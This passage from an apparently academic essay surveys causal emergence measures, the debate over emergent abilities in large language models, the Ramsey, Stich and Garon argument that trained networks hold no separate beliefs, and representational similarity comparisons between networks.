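| All four together | 0 bits |

Grouping C with D is a mistake because they behave differently. Someone who knows only that the system was in C or D can predict very little.

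*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) explains the rise by splitting effective information into two factors. These are size, which is the logarithm of the number of states, and effectiveness, which reaches its maximum of 1 when each state reliably leads to one next state that no other state leads to. The four-state description has a size of 2 bits and an effectiveness of 0.41, while the two-state description has a size of 1 bit and an effectiveness of 1. Grouping halves the size but more than doubles the effectiveness. The contrast grows with the number of random states. In Hoel's version, with seven random states and one fixed, the detailed description has 0.55 bits of effective information. With 999 random states it would have about 0.01 bits, while the coarse description would still have 1.

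A coarse description can have higher effective information even when a system has no randomness. Hoel also describes a network of six AND gates, which come on only when both their inputs are on. Its behaviour is predictable, but many of its states lead to the same next state, so its effective information is only 2.43 bits. A suitable grouping raises this to 3 bits. A trained neural network with fixed weights also tends to lose distinctions between its inputs as it processes them, so a coarse description could have an advantage there too.

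### Does the gain show causation or emergence?

In the four-state example, the whole gain comes from changing how often the researcher sets the system to D. Under the detailed description, they do this a quarter of the time, and under the coarse one, half the time. If they kept the detailed description but set the system to D half the time and to A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the effective information would also be 1 bit. If they kept the coarse description but set the system to D only a quarter of the time, it would drop to 0.81 bits.

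In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to this change because he thinks the probabilities at the coarse scale should be sums of those at the fine scale. If they are, a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a coarse description can never have more information than a detailed one. Hoel gives the states at each scale equal probability so that the measure depends only on the system's causal structure, much as a randomised trial removes the influence of who would normally take a drug. He compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code, which lets people send messages reliably over a noisy line by using only some of the possible signals. The comparison is a good one, but a code helps only if the sender uses it, and whether anything in a brain drives its neurons with the probabilities that the measure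 assumes is an empirical question.

*Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) argues that the coarse description gives a better explanation without adding any causal power. Nobody can set the system to X without setting it to A, B or C, so every intervention at the coarse scale is also an intervention at the fine one. Dewhurst identifies what emerges as a "real pattern", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a regularity that a higher-level description captures more efficiently than a complete record of the details. On this reading, effective information is not a reply to Kim's argument against the causal powers of emergent properties, but it could still measure the advantage of explaining an action by thirst instead of by the state of every neuron.

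A more practical problem is that the measure can favor grouping states that have different effects. In an example from Hoel, seven states each have their own pattern of transitions, yet grouping them raises effective information from 0.81 bits to 1. The effect of putting the system into the group then depends on which member the researcher chooses. Averaging over the members gives a definite number but can hide important differences between them. Doctors once had a similar problem with total cholesterol, which combines a type that raises the risk of heart disease with one associated with a lower risk.

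### Other measures of causation and other scales

One possible reply to the critics is that causal emergence does not depend on effective information. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causation from fields including philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. A later version, *Consilience in Causation*, describes a test system with sixteen detailed states grouped into two, ON and OFF.

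The measures agree because they all combine a cause's sufficiency and its necessity. Sufficiency is the probability that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessity is the probability that the effect does not happen when the cause is absent. In the four-state system, A leads to C with probability 1/3, so its sufficiency for C is 1/3. If the system starts in one of the other three states, chosen at random, it reaches C with probability 2/9, so the necessity of A for C is 7/9. After the grouping, X always leads to X and D never does, so the sufficiency and necessity of X for X are both 1.

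Comolatti and Hoel do not find causal emergence in every case, since the detailed description usually has the stronger causal relationships when it leaves no uncertainty about causes or effects. Still, the agreement across their measures makes it unlikely that causal emergence is a quirk of one formula. This agreement is a much weaker reply to Dewhurst, because a coarse relationship can be stronger on a dozen measures without involving a new power. Comolatti and Hoel allow that the gain may be in causal work, information or explanation, depending on the measure.

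*Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) presents a revised theory that drops effective information and the search for a single best scale. Hoel follows a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones and credits each scale with whatever it adds to the strength of the causal relationships. If strength is measured as effectiveness, the four-state system starts at 0.41, rises to 0.58 when A is grouped with B, and reaches 1 when C is added to the group, so two scales contribute. Jansma and Hoel apply the revised theory to all possible groupings. In one of their examples, a six-state system, the detailed description scores 0.63. Grouping the states into suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while an unsuitable grouping of the same size lowers it to 0.13.

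The revision allows a brain to have important states at several scales, from single neurons to whole regions, which the 2013 theory did not. Hoel also discards any grouping whose behaviour over time is inconsistent with that of the detailed system. But his demonstrations still treat all the states at each scale as equally likely settings, so Aaronson's objection still partly applies. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the choice of grouping as part of any theory of emergence, because the same detailed system can count as emergent under one grouping but not another. It requires a usable grouping to reproduce the system's behaviour at the coarse scale reasonably well, and each coarse state to stand in reasonably well for the detailed states it summarises.

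### Multiple realisation across trained networks

Effective information compares different descriptions of one system. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, instead compare different systems, as Putnam's argument did with animals, but they use artificial neural networks. Each network had 500 units with fixed, random feedback connections, followed by a layer of ten units that learned during training. The networks were trained to predict the next step of a chaotic process, such as the Lorenz system. In each experiment, the researchers trained networks with 100 different combinations of fixed settings, such as the strength of the feedback and how fast the units responded.

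They then measured how much information the learned representation contained about a network's settings, compared with the raw activity of its 500 units. A score of 0 means that it contained just as much, and a score of 1 means that it contained none. During training, the average score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96. By the end, the settings made very little difference to what the researchers measured in the representation but still affected the units' activity, which makes this an example of multiple realisation in a system where researchers can inspect every unit.

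Only about half of the networks' convergence depended on learning the task. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the training targets, so that there was no real pattern over time to learn, the score still rose to about 0.85 before levelling off. The score is also limited as a test of sameness, because it uses only how much information each network's representation contains about the true state of the chaotic process. Two networks could contain the same amount and still arrange it differently.

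### Contextual emergence

None of these measures refers to minds, so a group of brain states could score highly without corresponding to anything a psychologist would recognise. Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2005), in *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, start from the mental side instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of mental states that exclude each other and together cover every case, such as wakefulness and sleep.
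2. Put all the neural states that occur with the same mental state into one group.
3. Check that the groups are stable, meaning that a slight change in how the neurons behave would not alter the overall pattern of movement between them.

After the second step, the groups match the mental states one to one only because the researcher defined them that way, so the third step is the real test. Wakefulness and sleep can pass it because, on a suitable timescale, the brain keeps alternating between the two groups. A finer set of mental states, such as particular experiences, needs a different kind of stability. The brain must be able to get from any group to any other, and over time its state must become independent of its starting state.

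In the most favourable cases, the groups form a generating partition, which means that the sequence of groups the system passes through identifies its exact state, even though each group contains many states. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles at every step and loses any whole part. Starting from 0.3, it becomes 0.6, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 again. If each value is labelled L when it is below one half and R otherwise, the sequence is L, R, L, L, R, R. These labels are the binary digits of 0.3, with L for 0 and R for 1, so a long enough sequence gives the starting number to any desired precision.

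A different grouping of the same numbers fails to identify the starting value. Suppose the labels are M for the middle half, from 0.25 to 0.75, and O for everything outside it. Starting from 0.3 gives M, M, O, M, O. Starting from 0.7 gives the values 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which have the same labels. The two label sequences will never differ, so observing them for longer cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0.7.

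The mapping from neural states to mental states could therefore be many-to-one at any one moment but one-to-one over time, with a person's whole sequence of mental states matching only one course of neural activity. This holds only if the mental states form a generating partition. Wakefulness and sleep do not, so even a perfect sleep diary would not determine the exact state of someone's neurons.

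The method requires mental states that are already well defined, as Atmanspacher and beim Graben acknowledge. They hold that a neural description is necessary but not sufficient for a description of the mind, and that psychology has to supply the missing context. Well-defined states can be hard to specify, since a drowsy person, for example, is not clearly awake or asleep. Atmanspacher and beim Graben also say that their theory covers only how neural and mental states are related in each individual case, not whether the relation is many-to-one or one-to-one in general. It therefore gives no independent support to the idea that minds and brains match one to one.

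If the neural groups for a set of mental states are unstable, Atmanspacher and beim Graben regard this as very strong evidence against those psychological categories, however plausible psychologists find them. They also suggest that psychology has so many competing models partly because researchers choose categories that have no well-defined translation into each other. Testing these ideas on a brain would be difficult, because mathematicians know generating partitions for only a few systems, most of them far simpler than a brain.

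### Gradual change that looks sudden

The choice of scale also affects whether change looks gradual or abrupt. Suppose a language model has to produce an answer of ten tokens, the words, parts of words or digits that such models write one at a time. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
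|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only about 0.005 to the probability of a perfect answer, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.65. Someone who counted only perfect answers would see almost no change for a long time and then a rapid rise. The relation is far from linear, but a very short formula explains it.

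This arithmetic became important in a dispute about large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They catalogued 137 such abilities. Their definition compares models of different sizes, whereas philosophers use "emergent" to describe the relation between a single system and its parts.

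Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they counted only perfect answers, but it improved smoothly with model size when they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the small models got more answers completely right than chance would predict, which earlier tests had too few questions to detect.

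Schaeffer and his colleagues found the same pattern in published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also created apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

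Their formula assumes that a model's errors on different tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is false. If a model either understood a problem completely or got every token wrong, a *p* of 0.5 would give perfect answers half the time rather than once in a thousand. The formula still reproduced the general shape of the published curves, but it cannot establish that every ability improves gradually. In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

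Since then, the debate has moved from the shape of the curves to other evidence that might support a claim of emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a claim as stronger if the jump remains when the scoring rule, test questions and prompt change, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review the research and conclude that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not all. In some cases, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without. Suppose that three runs in ten succeed at one size and six in ten at a larger size. The average rises gradually, although no single run is halfway. An average can therefore hide an abrupt change, which is the opposite of the problem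 that Schaeffer and his colleagues found.

Berti and colleagues think the shape of a performance curve cannot show whether an ability is emergent, and they adopt a standard from David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. It requires researchers to find a few coarse variables inside the network whose values are enough to explain or predict its behaviour without the individual weights and activations. Researchers can then intervene on those variables and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. They have begun to find such evidence for a few abilities, but most of the 137 in the original catalogue remain untested.

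## Small trained networks: the argument that they hold no separate beliefs

The best-known argument for the mapping claim comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990), which uses two small networks trained to judge whether simple sentences about animals are true. Based on how the networks stored what they had learned, the paper argues that if human memory works the same way, beliefs do not exist. The paper, which many writers cite from a 1991 reprint, drew replies for years. It is about beliefs and memories, but it says the argument extends to desires, hopes and other states whose content a sentence can express. Whether the argument also applies to conscious states such as pain is a separate question.

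### What common sense assumes about beliefs

People ordinarily explain what others do by what they believe and want. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that could turn out to be false, and they think it makes three assumptions, which together they call propositional modularity:

1. Beliefs are separate. A person can gain or lose one while the others stay as they were. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
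2. Beliefs have meanings, and generalisations about people depend on those meanings. For example, people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
3. Beliefs are individually causal. On any particular occasion, a given belief either helps to produce a conclusion or an action, or it does not.

An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates individual causation. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. On the common-sense view, one of these is true even if nobody ever finds out which.

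Most earlier computer models of memory fitted these assumptions. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "Cats have paws" without disturbing anything else. The programmer can also check whether a particular search through the memory activated that node.

### Networks A and B

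Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encoded an animal and the other eight encoded a feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 followed by 00001111. An output near 1 meant "true" and one near 0 meant "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation on sixteen propositions, ten true and six false. They stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

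The task is harder than it looks, as four of the propositions show:

| Proposition | Code for the animal | Code for the feature | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | False |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | False |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |

For fish, changing "scales" to "legs" switches on the fifth and sixth feature units and changes the answer from true to false. For cats, changing "gills" to "fur" switches on the same two units but changes the answer from false to true. Without a hidden layer, those two units would always push the output in the same direction, so no choice of weights could give all four answers, as with XOR. Network A therefore needs its hidden units, and the effect of one part of the input depends on the rest.

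After training, the network also gave correct answers to two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). Two answers are weak evidence of a general ability. The coding may also have helped, since every unit that is on for "legs" is also on for "fleas", and the network had already been trained to classify "Cats have fleas" as true.

Network A stores everything it has learned in 73 numbers. Of these, 64 are weights from the input units to the hidden units, four are weights from the hidden units to the output unit, and five are biases, one for each hidden unit and one for the output unit. A bias is a number added to a unit's total input, and it does the same job as a threshold.

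Network B had the same design and was trained in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks ended up with different weights and biases throughout. No particular weight or group of weights in Network B held the new fact.

### Two conclusions and a condition

One of the two conclusions Ramsey and colleagues draw is that no part of either network is the belief that dogs have fur. Every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these helps with many propositions. They say it makes no sense to ask whether a stored proposition played a part in a particular answer from Network A, although it does make sense to ask this of a semantic network.

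The other conclusion concerns different networks that store the same proposition. Networks A and B both store the fact that dogs have fur, as would a network trained on a few more or fewer propositions, but each would have its own weights. In common-sense psychology, the people who believe that dogs have fur are a real psychological group, about whom there are laws. But the corresponding networks, when described by their units and weights, are "a chaotically disjunctive set". Fodor, who suggested putting the argument this way, made a similar point about the endless physical forms that a payment can take.

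Both conclusions apply to human beings only if the best account of human memory is a network with three characteristics. It must spread its information widely over weights and biases, and its individual hidden units must not stand for anything in particular. It must also be a rival to other psychological theories of memory, rather than an account of how neurons implement one of them. A network that merely showed how the brain builds a semantic network would not be evidence against the existence of beliefs.

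The three authors said it was too early to tell whether human memory is like this. They pointed out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can reverse the argument and conclude that this kind of connectionism is wrong, so they expected some of connectionism's harshest critics to welcome the argument.

The condition also gives them a quick answer to critics who found the networks unrealistic. Daniel Dennett, among others, doubted that anyone could train such a network to recognise even a few thousand propositions. Large language models have since removed that doubt, but a related objection remains. People can learn from a single sentence where the car keys are, while Network A has to be retrained to add one proposition. If this shows that human memory works differently, the argument does not apply to people, though it may still apply to artificial networks.

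### A hidden code, activation patterns and dispositions

Several critics replied that the networks might contain separate beliefs in a form that is hard to see. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody looking at the memory could say where the sentence is. Someone who understood the system could still delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network could have a hidden code like this and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they say the critics must show that such a code is likely, not just possible. Researchers have since searched for one in language models, which are vastly larger.

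A more specific suggestion is that a belief is the activation pattern of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), presumably in hundredths. Each proposition produces its own pattern, which is a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and his co-authors answer that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although they may not have thought about it today. They have held thousands of other beliefs at the same time, but a network has at most one activation pattern at any moment.

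The belief could instead be the network's disposition to produce that pattern when it receives the proposition. A disposition lasts even when nothing triggers it, just as a sugar cube is soluble while it is dry. The objection is that these dispositions are not separate, because the same weights give Network A its dispositions to respond to "Dogs have fur" and to "Cats have fur". There seems to be no way for one of them to contribute to an inference while the other plays no part, as Clouseau's belief about the hotel may have played no part in his.

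These answers assume that a single kind of network state must do everything that beliefs do. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sees no reason to assume this. The network's weights and learning history might explain its standing beliefs, and its activation pattern might explain the belief active on a particular occasion. Egan adds that models built from sentence-like symbols have a similar problem, because they do not have room for a separate symbol for everything a person believes.

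That division of labour answers the objection about how long beliefs last. It doesn't yet answer the question about Clouseau, because an activation pattern shows what the network is processing but not which of its stored facts influenced the result.

### Which belief was the cause?

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich gives the example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. This person would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. By this test, the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not. The result is the same however the brain stores the two beliefs, so the test does not involve looking for parts of the network.

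Stich replies that the test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau reasoned only from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then not count as a cause under Clark's test, although it was the only cause. Stich points out that people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

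This difficulty is real, but it also arises outside networks. The same test gives the wrong answer when one stone breaks a window that a second stone would have broken a moment later. Clark's proposal has another problem that does concern networks. To apply it to Network A, we need some idea of what the network would have been like without one of its facts but otherwise unchanged. If the facts are inseparable, there may be no such network.

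In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) attack the assumption that items encoded by the same units and connections are inseparable. As they understand the original argument, it assumes that when the units and connections that encode one item are active, every other item they encode must be active too. As a counterexample, they offer what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

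Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose that one unit, which adds up its two weighted inputs and has no threshold, has to store two items. It should give 6 when the inputs are 1 and 1, and 2 when they are 1 and −1.

| Weights | Output for inputs 1 and 1 | Output for inputs 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (first item only) | 6 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 (second item only) | 0 | 2 |
| 4 and 2 (both items) | 6 | 2 |

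The weights in the last row are the sums of those above them, so each weight helps to store both items. But subtracting 1 from the first weight and −1 from the second deletes the second item and leaves the first intact. It also makes sense to ask which item was responsible for an output. When the inputs are 1 and 1, the first item's share of the weights contributes 3 + 3 = 6 and the second's contributes 1 − 1 = 0.

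A defender of the original argument can best reply that the example is unusually convenient. It works because the unit is linear and the two sets of inputs are at right angles, meaning that the products of their matching numbers add up to zero (1 × 1 + 1 × −1). In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight input units and share six of them, and the hidden units respond non-linearly. The defender could also reply that anything separate in such a network is not truly distributed, but that is hard to maintain here, because neither weight belongs to one item alone. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to make stored facts inseparable, but whether Network A's facts can be separated remains open.

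### Does common sense require separate parts?

The replies so far look for separate beliefs inside the network. Egan argues that nobody needs to find them there, and sets out the original argument in four steps:

1. The network has no separate part that represents an individual proposition.
2. So the representation of an individual proposition plays no causal role in what the network does.
3. Folk psychology says that individual beliefs do play causal roles.
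4. So if the best models of human thought are networks like this, folk psychology is false.

The second step is the weak one, because it follows from the first only if a representation must be a separate part to have effects, and the original paper does not argue that it must.

Egan supports this with an example from genetics. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. Egan thinks the general laws of biochemistry are unlikely to mention the gene's complicated chemical structure, but the gene can still be a distinct cause in genetics. In the same way, a belief can be separate and causal in psychology even if a theory of units and weights has no name for whatever underlies it.

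Egan thinks common sense includes almost no claims about what underlies beliefs, and calls this view minimalism. Children can explain behaviour through beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have any opinion about how the mind stores these states. If minimalism is right, folk psychology could still be false, but only in extraordinary circumstances. For example, if Martians controlled people's movements remotely, people's own beliefs and desires would not cause their behaviour.

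In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing a weak and a strong reading of propositional modularity. On the weak reading, the brain must somehow give rise to separate beliefs. This is plausible, but it demands too little for a discovery about networks to refute it. On the strong reading, the brain's machinery must have separate parts for separate beliefs. Discoveries about networks might well refute that, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that common sense is committed to it.

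Other critics question whether common sense treats beliefs as separate. Egan notes that someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also stops believing that nobody can ring them, so it may be impossible to lose exactly one belief. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that beliefs are only partly separate, keeping some individuality but depending on one another to a moderate degree. If Corbí is right, the contrast with Network A is less sharp, but it remains, because people can still learn where the keys are without any noticeable change in what they believe about fish.

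The philosopher Martin Davies argued for a stricter standard. Someone who knows that Oscar is a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried, and can make the same inference about Elmer. Davies held that both inferences must come from one internal state, the person's grasp of the concept of a bachelor. Distributed networks seem to have no such state. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, accepted that a network's patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have only a family resemblance. Davies concluded that a creature built like this would not be a believer. Egan replies that people must grasp concepts according to common sense, but that it is up to scientists to find out what grasping one involves.

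Minimalism is a good defence of beliefs, but it doesn't help anyone read them from a network. Egan claims only that people can have beliefs even if distributed networks contain no states that anyone could identify with beliefs. Her defence is therefore compatible with the mapping claim.

Stich himself later doubted the final step of the argument, which infers that beliefs do not exist because folk psychology fails. The original paper had already recognised that a mistaken theory can be about real things. Ptolemy's theory of the planets was badly wrong, but the planets exist. Chemists decided, however, that phlogiston, the substance supposed to escape from burning objects, had never existed. The paper offered no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart and called it a judgement call.

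Stich looked for such a rule in theories of how words refer to things. If a word refers only to something that fits nearly everything a theory says about it, a few mistakes in the theory are enough to imply that almost anything doesn't exist. But if a word can refer to something the theory describes very badly, then perhaps phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich came to think that there is no correct theory of reference for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. This casts doubt on the conclusion that there are no beliefs, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that Network A has no states that match beliefs one to one.

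### Differences that are only relabelling

The claim that networks with the same fact have nothing in common needs a separate check, because two networks with different weights can still work the same way. Swapping two of Network A's hidden units, along with all their weights and biases, changes only the order in which the units are listed. Its four hidden units can be listed in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders.

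If the units are logistic, each one can also be turned upside down. A logistic unit with total input *z* has the activation σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is the usual S-shaped curve. Reversing the sign of *z* turns an activation of *h* into 1 − *h*. Suppose that the weight from a hidden unit to the output unit is *v*, so that the hidden unit contributes *vh*. The inversion has three steps:

1. Reverse the sign of the hidden unit's bias and of every weight leading into it. Its activation is now 1 − *h*.
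2. Reverse the sign of the weight to the output unit. The contribution is now −*v*(1 − *h*), which equals *vh* − *v*.
3. Add *v* to the output unit's bias. The total is the same as it was at the start.

Inverting the first hidden unit would change Network A's pattern for "Dogs have fur" from (21, 75, 73, 12) to (79, 75, 73, 12), but the network would still give the same answer to every input. Each of the four units can be inverted or left alone, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each of the 24 orders. That makes 24 × 16 = 384 settings of the weights and biases for the same function, unless two units are identical or a unit has no effect on the output.

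Comparing these 384 networks number by number would reveal many large differences, none of which matter. A list of differences between the weights of Networks A and B is therefore poor evidence that the two have nothing in common. It is also poor evidence about the seventeenth proposition, since two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions, starting from different random weights, would normally differ too.

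But relabelling cannot account for every difference. Sixteen input units that are each on or off have 65,536 possible patterns, and Network A was trained on only 16 of them. Two networks can give the same outputs for those 16 patterns and different outputs for almost any of the others, in which case they compute different functions. To find what such networks share, researchers need a comparison that ignores relabelling but still detects real differences.

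Distances between activation patterns are suitable for this because they stay the same when hidden units are reordered or inverted. Inverting a unit changes activations of 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.3, which are still 0.5 apart.

### Comparing distances between patterns

Distances first became important in a different dispute. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that a network's activation space captures meaning by placing similar things at nearby points. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how anyone could use this to compare two networks, or two people. Points in two spaces can be compared only if the spaces are the same, and they thought this required the dimensions to have the same meanings. But sameness of meaning was what the theory was supposed to explain. They also objected that if a thought's meaning depends on its place among all the person's other thoughts, no two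 people would ever mean the same thing, and communication would be impossible.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that meaning depends on relations between points but denied that the relations are impossible to compare. Their answer was to ignore the dimensions and compare only distances. A small invented example shows the idea:

| Colour | Network with one hidden unit | Network with two hidden units |
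|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1 | (0.80, 0.30) |
| Purple | 0.2 | (0.74, 0.38) |
| Green | 0.9 | (0.32, 0.94) |

The two networks arrange the colours in the same way, although they have no activation in common and have different numbers of units. In both, the distance is 0.1 between red and purple, 0.7 between purple and green, and 0.8 between red and green.

To compare two real networks, Laakso and Cottrell give both the same inputs and calculate the distance between every pair of activation patterns in each. They then correlate the two lists of distances. The correlation is 1 if the patterns are arranged the same way apart from overall size, and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. With 627 inputs there are 627 × 626 ÷ 2 = 196,251 pairs.

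Their inputs were measurements of the light reflected by 627 colour samples, and the networks had to classify each sample as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways:

- as twelve numbers, one for each of twelve wavelengths;
- as the same twelve numbers in binary, which took 96 input units;
- with each of the twelve numbers spread over five units;
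- as the sample's position in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

The list was in order of colour, so a position in it carried some information about the colour.

In a first experiment, they trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units and different starting weights. In a second, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only two encodings, the wavelengths (now 61 of them) and the list position. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

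| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights (first experiment) | Above 0.87 |
| Different encodings, list position excluded (first experiment) | Above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, three to ten hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Wavelengths against list position (second experiment) | About 0.3 |

The agreement among networks with the same encoding is impressive, and they did not reach it by copying the arrangement of their inputs. In the second experiment, the correlation between the hidden patterns and the inputs averaged only 0.23 for wavelengths and 0.33 for list position.

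The agreement across encodings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plain numbers and the numbers spread over five units were already almost perfectly correlated as inputs, and the binary version had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the list position encoding was really different. Networks that used it agreed less with the others in the first experiment and hardly at all in the second, although they had learned the same five colour names. A correlation of 0.3 means that one set of distances accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other, compared with 86 per cent for a correlation of 0.93. Laakso and Cottrell thought that shorter training was the most likely reason for the low correlation.

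These results mainly affect Ramsey, Stich and Garon's conclusion that networks with the same knowledge have nothing in common. Networks with quite different weights can share an arrangement of activation patterns, and anyone can describe that arrangement using only units and activations. The same method would work for Networks A and B, by comparing the 120 distances among the sixteen propositions they both learned. But even a perfect match would not refute the other conclusion. The arrangement belongs to the whole set of patterns, so it does not identify any part of the network as the belief that dogs have fur. It also consists of temporary activation patterns, and does not show which stored facts were responsible for an answer.

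Fodor and Lepore were also unpersuaded, replying that meanings can't be similar unless there is also such a thing as the same meaning. The method does define a perfect match, a correlation of 1, which the 384 versions of Network A would all achieve with each other. But a perfect match of distances shows only that two networks treat the same inputs as similar, not why they do, so it is not quite a match of meaning. If all the red samples in a collection happened to be shiny and all the green ones matt, a network that responded to colour and one that responded to shine could arrange them identically.

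Conversely, two networks can draw the same distinctions even when their distances agree only partly. Both might put dogs, cats and fish into three clear groups, but one might place the cats nearer to the dogs and the other nearer to the fish. A low correlation therefore does not show that networks lack common categories.

Comparison by distances is now widespread in neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to compare brain recordings with computer models, because it is hard to say which unit of a model should correspond to which measurement from a brain. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about mechanisms from such comparisons, and suggest that this may explain some contradictory findings about how closely image networks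 resemble primate visual systems. There are now many rival measures of similarity, and according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, it is still an open question what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

Whether networks agree also depends on what they have learned. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wider range of networks. Networks that classified colours arranged them consistently, and in a way that matched how people judge colours to be related. In networks that classified faces, the relations between the faces varied from one network to another, and some of those relations may have had little to do with which faces look alike to people.

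## Matching conscious states to patterns of network activity

### Why the argument about beliefs does not carry over

Ramsey, Stich and Garon denied that beliefs are activation patterns because beliefs last and patterns do not. Their objection gives no reason to deny that a toothache is an activation pattern, because conscious experiences, like activation patterns, are brief. A toothache comes and goes, and it is absent during dreamless sleep.

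People can have several experiences at once. Someone reading a book may see the page, hear traffic and feel the chair. This seems too much for a single pattern, but a brain contains many networks, so each experience could have its own pattern.

The objection that a network's dispositions all share the same weights does not apply to activation patterns either. A pattern is present on some occasions and absent on others, so researchers can sensibly ask whether it helped cause a particular action. Someone could accept everything Ramsey and his colleagues wrote about beliefs and still hold that every experience has its own pattern. This only removes an objection to matching experiences with patterns, and is not evidence that they match.

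### Experiences as stable patterns

*A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) identifies every conscious experience with a stable activation pattern in one of the brain's networks.

Most theories explain consciousness by what the brain does with information. O'Brien and Opie call these process theories. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, for example, many specialised unconscious processes compete, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. O'Brien and Opie call their own theory a vehicle theory because it explains consciousness by the kind of thing that carries the information, regardless of what the brain does with it afterwards.

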